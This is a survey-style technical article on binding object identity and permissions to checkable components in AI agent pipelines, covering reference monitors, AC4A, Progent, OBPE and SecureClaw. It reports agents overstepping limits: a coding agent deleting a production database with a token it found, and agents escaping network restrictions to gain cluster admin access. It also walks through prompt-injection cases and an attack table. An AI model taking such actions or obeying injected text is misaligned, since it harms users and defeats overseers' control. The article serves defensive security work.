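# Binding object identity and permissions to verifiable execution components in AI agent pipelines

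## Objects, permissions and components that can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as an email search or a payment service, so that it can carry out tasks for a person as well as answer questions. Acting for someone requires establishing which object the action applies to and whether that person is permitted to take that action on it. A chatbot can mostly do without these two facts. Language models make mistakes about both, and an attacker who can insert text into a model's input can cause such mistakes deliberately. One family of security designs uses ordinary software instead of the model to keep track of objects and permissions, and another component can check that software's output. Most of the ideas behind these designs come from operating systems and are decades older than language models.

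### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop on behalf of a user. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to give it. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes the next call, and the loop continues until the model judges the task finished. The model produces only text, and other software turns that text into actions such as sending an email or moving money, so a check can be placed between the model's output and the action. "Agent runtime" here means the model together with the loop software that plans and proposes calls.

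The weak point is the model's input. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. A sentence in an email can therefore work as an instruction if it reads like one. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by planting instructions in documents, emails or web pages that an agent will read.

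### An invoice to pay

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice (invoice 42, version 3, for $4,200). The agent searches the company mailbox for the invoice, and in one of the emails it reads, an attacker asks for payment to another account.

The invoice and the supplier's record, which includes its bank details, are both objects, meaning things that an action reads or changes. Object identity means the facts that distinguish one object from every other. For the invoice, these are its number, the supplier that issued it and its version. The clerk is the principal, the person or service on whose authority the payment happens. A permission is a rule that allows a given principal to perform a given operation on a given object or set of objects. For example, a permission could allow this clerk to pay approved invoices from this supplier.

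The agent uses the clerk's valid login, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. If the model copies the account number from the attacker's email, the bank receives a well-formed order from a known customer. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on a software developer. The developer asks an agent to summarize recent issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and one issue contains hidden instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, send it to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's own privileges, so each step is an ordinary local action and the logs show only legitimate-looking tool calls.

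Even without an attacker, a model can pay version 2 of the invoice, or invoice 24, by mistake. In its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports testing for harmful actions, including unauthorized transactions and data loss, in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI found these significantly less likely than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not guarantee they won't happen.

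For the clerk's payment to come out right, four links have to hold:

1. Name to object. "The supplier's invoice" has to lead to invoice 42, version 3, and from there to the bank account on record for that supplier.
2. Object to permission. The clerk needs the right to pay this invoice, and a general right to use the payment tool does not settle that.
3. Approval to request. If a manager approves $4,200 to the supplier's account, the request that runs must have that amount and that account in it.
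4. Request to effect. The bank has to carry out that request and no other, once.

The links can fail separately. A careless retry after a network timeout can still pay the supplier twice, even when the first three links are intact. If only the last two are intact, the attacker receives a single payment of exactly $4,200 with the manager's approval.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered this problem long before AI agents existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too. A user learned the billing file's name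 and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. He found the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could reject file names in its own directory, but some users might have legitimate access there. It could keep a list of sensitive files, but someone would have to change the compiler for each new one. His team added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. When he last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

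Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it, so it "both identifies the file and authorizes the compiler to write there". The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on, and typing the file's name would not give the compiler access.

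Any text an agent runtime reads can misdirect it, just as the user misdirected the compiler by typing the wrong file name. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same comparison in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which advises builders to treat prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", because detection, training and data marking all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

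*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that capability systems, which join an object's name to the right to use it, are fundamentally different from ordinary access control, which checks permission separately. It also gives the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks for programs. Capabilities stop an agent from reaching objects outside its authority but don't prevent a bad choice among the objects inside it, so an agent that rightfully holds capabilities for two suppliers' accounts can still pay the wrong supplier. The same limit applies to designs that give the model a reference ID, an unguessable token that stands in for protected data.

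### What "verifiable" can mean

People call a component verifiable in at least three senses, and they are worth keeping apart.

The simplest way to check a component is to recompute its output. If the component follows fixed rules, another component can run the same rules on the same input and compare the results. This works for the decisions of a policy engine, which is software that returns "allow" or "refuse" based on written rules. It also works for a request digest, a short value that is computed from a payment request and changes if any field of the request changes. It usually doesn't work for a language model's output, since the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

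Components can use signatures to check records that they cannot check by recomputation. For example, no program can recompute a manager's decision to approve a payment, but the manager can sign a record of it. Any component with the matching public key can then check who signed the record and whether it has been altered since.

The third sense is proof. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical argument about a component's output or about the component itself. An argument of the second kind might show that the policy engine never permits a payment to an account missing from the supplier register. Such a proof covers every input the engine could receive, whereas recomputation confirms one decision on one input, but it holds only if the proof's model of the engine matches the software that runs.

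None of the three shows that the output is true or that anyone wanted it. Suppose a fraudster persuaded someone last week to change the supplier's bank details. The digest matches, the manager's signature is genuine, and the account is in the register as the proof requires, but the money goes to the fraudster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, says that authentication establishes where something came from and should not by itself confer trust. It adds that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user intended, and lists this as an open research problem.

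### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The position paper's main claim is that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The central piece is the reference monitor, software that permits or refuses each requested action according to a policy. In the invoice case, it would sit between the agent runtime and the payment service and let through only the payments the policy allows, whatever the model proposes.

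This works only under complete mediation, which means every request must pass through the monitor. If the agent also has a web browser with the clerk's bank session open, even a careful monitor on the payment tool protects very little. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The paper includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor in it, and recommends keeping it small. The paper excludes the model and treats it as a potential attacker of the trusted parts, so the monitor's interfaces must withstand hostile requests, just as an operating system's kernel must withstand any call from a hostile program.

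On this view, a second language model is a poor monitor. In the earlier report by an overlapping team, Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search for those failures. The designs instead use an enforcement component, which is fixed-rule software that always gives the same decision for the same input.

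As evidence, the position paper goes through eleven real attacks on agents and marks which of five principles each one violated. The principles are complete mediation, least privilege (giving a component only the permissions its task needs), tamper resistance (preventing attackers from altering the trusted computing base), secure information flow (keeping sensitive data out of untrusted places) and the "human weak link" (designing for people who misread prompts or misconfigure policies).

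| Attack | What happened | Principles marked as violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot exfiltration | A hidden prompt in a message made Copilot gather private data and encode it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin exposed ports | A malicious website made the coding agent publish its file system at a public address | Least privilege, information flow |
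| ChatGPT SpAIware | Injected text entered ChatGPT's long-term memory and sent later conversations to an attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp command execution | The coding agent rewrote its own settings file, which let it run unauthorized code | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek account takeover | An uploaded file led the model to run a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
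| Terminal DiLLMa | Model output carried control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub issue steered the agent into copying personal data to an attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin secret leaks | Injected instructions made the agent send out stored secrets through its shell or browser | Least privilege, information flow |
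| Cursor AgentFlayer | A ticket in the project tracker Jira made the code editor leak credentials | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code exfiltration | A code file made the agent send out API keys through the command `ping` | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page got the agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

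The Claude Code case is the closest to the invoice case. The product required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. The permission covered the command regardless of the address it named, so `ping` could contact an attacker's address without approval.

The table marks all eleven attacks as violations of the information flow principle, six as violations of least privilege and only three as violations of complete mediation. These marks are matters of judgment, and the paper's text identifies further violations in SpAIware and AgentFlayer that the table omits. Ten of the eleven cases come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger. The cases show that the principles describe real failures, but not how common such failures are or whether a working product built on the principles would have stopped them with acceptable trade-offs.

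### The case for robust models

Many researchers and most model developers instead focus on training models to recognize and ignore injected instructions. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it has fallen a long way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition with 464 participants in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Later in 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark built from attacks in such competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen.

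In a harder test from the same system card, an automated attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models got 200 tries at each scenario. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Extra detectors that scan tool results cut this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many tries, but a patient attacker could get many tries at a company that pays thousands of invoices through agents.

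The position paper accepts that model-level defenses substantially reduce successful attacks, and that system-level controls take engineering effort, slow agents down and reduce the number of tasks they complete. It still argues that a model should not be the only security boundary. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so authorization that depends on the model's interpretation of them is unreliable. A model's behavior can also vary between runs, and even a deterministic model can be pushed into a prohibited action by a changed input. A monitor checks the requested action regardless of why the model requested it. The paper would let models do the reading and planning but keep the authorization of protected actions independent of them. The dispute is therefore less about whether to train robust models than about whether authorization should depend on them.

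The opposite objection, which is harder to answer, is that capable enough models will break out of whatever confines them. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off, used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around network restrictions. They compromised systems at the company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The package service was what Hardy calls a confused deputy, because it made outbound requests for the agents that they could not make themselves. The paper treats the incident as a failure of complete mediation, information flow and least privilege, and so as a reason to implement those principles properly. That reading is plausible, but it was made after the fact and would fit almost any breakout. The paper concedes that such containment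 is difficult to build and validate when it depends on large general-purpose services.

### Measuring attacks and completed work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a common benchmark for both approaches. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, and pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals. In one banking task, the agent must pay a bill given in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark places the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated bank or mailbox to determine which goals the agent met. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent could also fool the judge.

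AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and injection in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Papers define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues counted a run only if it had no harmful side effects, whereas *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models against injection, counts any run in which the user's task succeeds and notes that its scores can overlap. An agent that pays invoice 42 and then also pays the attacker would therefore pass only under *SecOPD*'s definition.

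The first version had 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* used, has 949. The workspace suite accounts for all of the increase, and the banking suite still has 144 pairs.

A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can mislead, because most evaluations use its fixed attack texts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the injections, based only on whether earlier ones had worked. On an agent running the older model GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Five defenses kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the rewritten attacks. Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a message said. A request such as "Pay invoice 42" is safer because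 it fixes the action, but the agent still has to get the amount and the account from outside the request.

The scores also don't show what caused a good result. AgentDojo checks the state of the bank at the end of the run, and the balance is unchanged whether the model ignored the attacker's email or a monitor refused the transfer.

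## Defining permissions over objects instead of tools

Permission to call `send_payment` does not specify which invoice an agent may pay or which account may receive the money. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and the attacker's text gets the agent to propose the same transfer to a different account. The tool and the amount stay the same, so a check on the tool's name allows both requests.

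`calendar.write` is just as coarse, and it can lead to harm even without an attacker. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) points out that a user who wants one event created has to give the agent access to the whole calendar interface. An agent asked to find room for a meeting could then delete other events to make room.

Permissions over objects need an inventory first. The builder lists the objects that the agent could affect, the operations on each one, and every interface through which those operations can happen. For the clerk's agent, the list might begin like this:

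| Object | Operations | Interfaces that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Read, approve, pay | Accounting API, accounting web page |
| Supplier record | Read, change bank details | Accounting API, spreadsheet import |
| Company bank account | Read balance, send payment | Payment API, bank website, batch payment file |

A rule on the payment API does not cover a batch file that the agent uploads through the bank's website. And an agent that can change a supplier's bank details can redirect a payment without breaking any rule about payments.

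### How AC4A compares need with grants

AC4A, which Sharma and Grossman published in March 2026, is a framework for enforcing permissions of this kind. It has no built-in definition of a calendar or an invoice, so each application supplies resource type trees, a list of actions and two functions. AC4A stores the user's grants and checks requests against them.

A resource type tree describes how objects nest. In the calendar's tree, Year is the root, Month is below Year, and Day is below Month. A path from the root, such as `Year::Month::Day`, is a resource type. A parent includes everything its children include, so a permission for October covers every day in October. An application can have several trees for the same objects. For example, it might arrange card transactions both by month and by how recent they are.

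A resource value specification fills in the path with values. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` refers to the events on October 15, 2026. A question mark matches any value, so `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)` means the 15th of every month in 2026. A permission pairs a specification with an action, such as read, write or create. AC4A treats the values as plain text, so it would accept a grant for a nonexistent month such as "Marchuary". This is harmless because no call will ever need that grant.

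When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and passes the endpoint's name and arguments to the application's permission function, which returns the permissions sufficient for the call. The application's other function, the difference function, takes a needed specification and a granted one and returns the part of the need that is still unmet.

Suppose the agent asks for all events from 14 to 16 October 2026, and the user has granted it read access to 14 and 15 October:

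1. The permission function returns three permissions: read 14 October, read 15 October and read 16 October.
2. AC4A collects the user's read grants and sets the remaining need to {14, 15, 16}.
3. It subtracts the grant for the 14th, which leaves {15, 16}.
4. It subtracts the grant for the 15th, which leaves {16}.
5. No grants are left and the remainder is not empty, so AC4A refuses the call. Its dashboard shows the user that 16 October is missing.

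AC4A checks each action separately, so permission to write on the 16th would not help. The result also depends on how finely the permission function describes the call. Sharma and Grossman allow a function to round up to whole months. The call would then require permission for all of October, and the agent would still lack permission for 28 days after the user added the 16th. Rounding up is safe, but it pushes the user to grant a whole month when the agent needs only three days.

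### Soundness and order independence

The check's reliability depends on the difference function D(N, H), which takes the set N of needed objects and the set H of objects that one grant covers, and returns the remainder. Sharma and Grossman call the function sound if it never returns anything outside N, but this condition is too weak. A function that always returns the empty set satisfies it, and would allow any call once the user had granted anything for the same action. A function that rounds a one-day grant up to the whole week also satisfies it, and would let an agent with a grant for 14 October read 16 October.

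What security requires is that the remainder keeps everything that the call needs and the grant does not cover:

N − H ⊆ D(N, H)

If every subtraction obeys this rule, the remainder after grants H₁ to Hₖ includes all of N − (H₁ ∪ … ∪ Hₖ), so an empty remainder proves that the grants together cover the need. The function may keep too much, as in one of the paper's examples, where an agent needs three tags and holds one, but a cautious function returns all three as unmet. The only errors such a function makes are refusals of calls it could have allowed.

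Order independence means that AC4A reaches the same decision whatever order it processes the grants in. Exact subtraction has this property, because removing the 14th and then the 15th leaves the same days as removing them the other way round. A cautious function can lose it, for example if it stores the need as a single stretch of days and can only trim from the front. Suppose a call needs the 14th, 15th and 16th, and the agent holds a separate grant for each day. In date order, the grants trim the stretch to nothing and AC4A allows the call. If the 15th comes first, the function can't remove a day from the middle, so it keeps all three. The grant for the 14th then trims one day, but the 16th is not at the front, so AC4A refuses the call. The refusal leaks no data, but the simplest way to check an enforcement component is to have a second component recompute its decision, and here that component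 could get a different answer by processing the same grants in another order.

### The two case studies

Sharma and Grossman first tried AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe, where the protected object was the history of earlier games. Without permissions, the agent could not list the games. With read permission it could list them but not delete any, and with write permission it could delete them too. On the game's web page, AC4A covered the history and the delete buttons with dark boxes until the user granted the matching permissions. For web pages, a configuration file replaces the permission function and links parts of the page to objects and actions.

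The other case study was a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The user granted read access to the calendar for June 2026. AC4A then refused requests to read July and to create an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights once it had read access to flight data, but could book flight DL 1847 only after the user granted "create" for that flight. It still could not read the credit card. The same permissions worked when the agent used the websites instead of the APIs.

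In these demonstrations, Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand. They report no attack success rate or utility, so we can't tell how often a working agent would stop because its user forgot to grant a permission. AC4A also can't yet express a condition on an amount. To allow purchases under $200, an application would have to model them as a separate type of object.

### Rules over arguments

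*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines permissions as rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, so a rule can limit amounts directly. For example, a rule could allow `send_payment` when the recipient is the supplier's account and the amount is at most 4,200. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule.

In Progent, a language model writes the policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it doesn't, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, a person or an approval rule must approve the change first.

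With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the figures reflect the rules and the model that wrote them. The initial policy without updates already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and human review of the policies reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that asking a person about each one would be bearable.

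Progent has the practical advantage of needing only the tool's name and arguments from the application. But each rule applies to one tool, so if the agent may also use `schedule_transfer`, someone has to write the limit on the supplier's account again for that tool. Sharma and Grossman cite this repetition in arguing for AC4A, which attaches the permission to the object so that it applies however the agent reaches it. But AC4A needs a correct mapping for every interface, so much of the repeated work moves from the policy author to the application's developer.

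### Permissions from relationships

Large companies had to manage permissions on objects well before AI agents. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Google Drive, YouTube, Calendar and other Google services use to decide who may do what. The system stores permissions as short records of the form `object#relation@user`. For example, `invoice:42#payer@17` would record that the clerk, user 17, may pay invoice 42. A service then queries Zanzibar to check whether a user has a given relation to an object.

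The user in a record can also be a group, and rules can derive one relation from another. One rule might make every editor of a document a viewer, and another might let a document inherit the viewers of its folder. A company could then put each new invoice in its supplier's folder, and the folder's viewers could see it without anyone writing a new permission. At the time of the paper, Zanzibar held more than two trillion access control lists and answered over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* describes how OpenFGA implements the same design in software that others can use.

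Pang and colleagues designed Zanzibar to avoid applying old permissions to new content. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something to it. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the permissions from before his removal, Bob can see the new text. Zanzibar prevents this by giving the service that stores the document a timestamped token to save with each version. The service sends the token with later access checks, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp.

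The advantage of this design for agents is that it can use relationships the company already maintains, but those relationships describe people. An agent that runs under the clerk's identity has all of the clerk's relations, including those to invoices unrelated to the task. The basic check also cannot take an amount or a destination account as input.

### An owner's ceiling and an agent's limits

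Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a design from the company Redpanda Data, adds a separate set of limits for each agent (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026, *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*). OBPE places a proxy between the agent and the services it uses. A trusted connector translates each call into a principal, an action, an object and the fields involved. The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the maximum permissions for any agent. The agent's builder can add an agent policy, which can only remove permissions.

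In the invoice case, the finance department could allow payments to registered suppliers, and the builder of the clerk's agent could restrict the agent to one of them. If the builder mistakenly wrote a rule allowing payments to unregistered accounts, the rule would have no effect. Millstone and colleagues prove that adding an agent policy never enlarges what the owner policy allows. The proof requires the platform to identify the agent in a way the agent can't influence, since an agent that could hide its identity would be limited only by the owner policy. The connector must also describe every field a policy may need to inspect.

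They tested a simplified version on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests, with 71 tasks and four models. The full experiment had 3,621 trials in several configurations. In the main comparison, every agent had the same six written rules for handling data, and some also had OBPE in front of the tools. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change reached the server.

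| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change reached the server | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did useful work that was also safe | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Most of the failures exposed data. Forbidden changes, which are closer to a misdirected payment, were much rarer to begin with. The raw figures also give more weight to scenarios with many variants. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each scenario family equally, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

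The drop in completed tasks is partly deliberate. Twelve of the 71 tasks involved a request that the policy denied or held for outside approval, and the agents with OBPE completed none of them. They completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which OBPE trimmed the request or the response. OBPE left only five tasks unchanged, too few to estimate how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

Some information still leaked. Four answers in the full experiment contained a protected email address that the agent had worked out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent filtered records by a hidden email field and read the number of matches: two for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". An agent allowed to filter by a field can therefore learn part of its contents without permission to read it.

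### Wrong mappings

AC4A and OBPE both depend on someone translating calls into objects correctly. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a calendar function that reports that a call needs access to January when the endpoint reads until the middle of February. AC4A would check for permission to read January, find that the agent has it, and let the agent read two extra weeks. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the most significant practical limit of AC4A.

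The sample code shows how easily a gap in permissions could appear. The calendar function classifies an endpoint by words such as "create" or "update" in its name and treats everything else as a read. If a developer later added an endpoint called `clear_events` that deletes everything in a time range, an agent with read permission could call it. On web pages, any element that the configuration file doesn't mention stays visible and usable, so a redesign can expose a previously blocked button. A safer default is to refuse anything that has no mapping, as OBPE's design requires.

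Even when the mapping is correct, a later step can fail. In 116 trials of OBPE's main comparison, the imitation server mishandled the combined filter from the agent and the policy, and in 65 of them it applied a broader filter than it should have. Excluding these trials changed the main result only slightly, to 40.5 points. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called ZTAC that guards against a related error. ZTAC identifies the object a call refers to before deciding on permission, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same object.

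### The deletion of a production database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an API token in an unrelated file and sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the hosting company. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so nothing in it showed that the volume held production data.

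Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could undo the deletion, but the API deleted them immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. A reviewer who looked only at the dashboard would have concluded that deletions were reversible. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too.

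The token also allowed far more than its purpose required. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts part of this. It confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the widest scope available, but lists narrower tokens, limited to a single workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and reports that Railway has since recovered all the data.

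Neither account shows that PocketOS could have had a token limited to managing domains. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are restricted by where they work, and the only option he describes as having "granular permissions" is a login for third-party apps. A token for the staging environment presumably could not have deleted a production volume, but a production token still might have, and PocketOS may have needed one to manage its live domains.

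Rules on the agent's listed tools might not have helped either, because the agent sent the request from the command line with a token it had found on disk. Without complete mediation, a permission over objects protects only the paths that go through the check. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that work at a lower level, such as AgentBound, which confines the processes that run an agent's tools. OBPE instead keeps the service's credential behind the proxy, where the agent can't read it. This protects only the credentials the builder puts there, so a forgotten token elsewhere on the machine would still work.

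## Giving the model references instead of protected data

A builder can keep protected data away from the agent, as OBPE does with credentials. When the agent requests an invoice, a trusted gateway puts the invoice in a protected store and returns a reference ID. The agent runtime can copy the ID into its notes, pass it to another agent or use it as a tool's argument, but only trusted components can exchange it for the invoice. Because the model never receives the invoice's account number, it can't mistype the number or repeat it to an attacker.

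*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) combines this read path with an executor that carries out only approved requests, and tests the two together and separately.

### What the ID's record holds

The ID is only a string, so the rules for using it have to live in a record next to the stored data. SecureClaw's records hold five facts besides the link to the data. For the clerk's invoice, they might look like this:

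| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The clerk | A colleague's agent finds the ID in a shared channel and uses it |
| Session | This morning's task | Injected text saves the ID in the agent's memory for use in a later task |
| Object version | Version 3 | The manager approves version 3 and the executor sends version 4 |
| Expiry | One hour | An ID in an old log file still works |
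| Permitted destinations | The manager's mailbox | The clerk's own agent sends the invoice to an outsider |

The list of destinations matters most when an attacker controls the runtime. Such a runtime has a genuine ID and works in the right session for the right caller, so checks on the other four fields pass.

### Making an ID that reveals nothing

Ma and Schmid suggest this construction:

ID = HMAC-SHA256(key, nonce ‖ session ‖ object)

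HMAC mixes a secret key into a hash function, so nobody can predict the output without the key. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* lists it as one of three approved general-purpose message authentication codes. The nonce is a value that the gateway uses only once, so two reads of the same invoice produce unrelated IDs. Trusted components find the data by looking up the ID in the store. An attacker can't decode the ID to recover the protected value, because the ID is neither a hash nor an encrypted copy of it.

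An attacker can still try to guess a valid ID. Ma and Schmid prove that the chance of success is at most q × N / 2^κ, plus a small term for any weakness in HMAC, where q is the number of guesses, N is the number of IDs in use and κ is the ID length in bits. A million guesses against a thousand 128-bit IDs would succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁰.

The construction still reveals to the runtime that a read happened, what type of data it returned, how long the ID lasts and whether the policy allowed a request.

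*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) computes the HMAC over the protected value and its type instead. Within a session, the same email address always gets the same ID, so the model can tell that two messages came from one sender. An observer can also see the repetition, but that is more acceptable in SlotGuard's setting, where the local runtime is trusted and the aim is to keep private data from the company that hosts the model.

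They also found that the form of a reference strongly affects the success rate. On 200 workflow tasks, generic labels such as "PATH" cut the success rate to 2.5% with all four models. References that still looked like file paths, with a folder name and a `.pdf` ending, gave success rates from 89.5% to 100%. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that Claude retrieves items more precisely when tools replace long random identifiers with readable names or even small numbers.

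SecureClaw's benchmark runs use short aliases such as `EMAIL_REF_3`, which are easier for a model to handle than a long, unreadable HMAC output. The aliases are also easy to guess, so their safety depends on the checks of caller and session.

### Invoice 42 from read to commit

Suppose the clerk's agent has to send the invoice to a manager for approval. SecureClaw handles this in four steps:

1. Read. The gateway stores the invoice and returns an ID, written here as INV_42, with a short summary: the supplier's name, $4,200, due Friday.
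2. Plan. The runtime uses the summary to decide that INV_42 should go to the manager.
3. Preview. The runtime proposes the email. The gateway adds the caller and session from the authenticated login and writes out the whole request, including the recipient, the channel and the invoice's version. The policy engine approves or refuses that exact request.
4. Commit. The executor, the only component that can call the email service, confirms that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not been spent. It then exchanges INV_42 for the invoice and sends it.

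If the runtime changes the recipient after the preview, the request digest no longer matches and the executor refuses the request. The refusal message comes from a fixed set of templates and includes a general action type, a reason code and a safe next step, such as saving a draft and asking for approval. The fixed wording keeps protected data out of the message, and the next step gives the agent a way to continue.

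As with capabilities, the model can still choose the wrong object. If an attacker's email contains an account number, the gateway turns that number into a token too, and the model can put that token into a payment.

### A fully compromised runtime

Ma and Schmid consider two kinds of attacker. One plants instructions in content that the agent reads. The other controls the runtime completely and can invent requests, alter recipients, reuse old approvals, mix up sessions and guess IDs.

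The design's guarantees depend on the gateway, the data store, the policy engine and the executor being trustworthy. An attacker who takes over the gateway can read whatever passes through it, and one who takes over the executor can carry out any action the executor has access to. The guarantees also require that clocks roughly agree, that the record of used approvals survives a crash, that the gateway recognizes every protected field, and that no sensitive read or external action bypasses these components, a condition the PocketOS agent would have broken.

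### Planning summaries

A model that sees only the ID INV_42 can't decide whether the invoice is urgent. SecureClaw's gateway therefore releases a planning summary with each ID. Security researchers call this declassification, the deliberate release of protected information.

Fixed code writes the summary. It keeps at most eight fields or items from each container, such as a list or a record, and cuts each text field at 512 characters. It also replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens and removes tags and markers that look suspicious. The limits apply to each container and each field, so a record with eight long text fields could still release about 4,000 characters.

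To measure what gets through, Ma and Schmid made 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one secret and compared the summaries of each pair. The summaries differed in 35 pairs, including every pair where the secret was in a subject line, in the first 512 characters of a message, among the first eight items of a list, or in the name of a payee written as plain text. They never differed when the secret was a well-formed email address, account number or web address. Because the cut depends on position and not on sensitivity, a salary in the second sentence of an email reaches the model, while the same salary further down does not.

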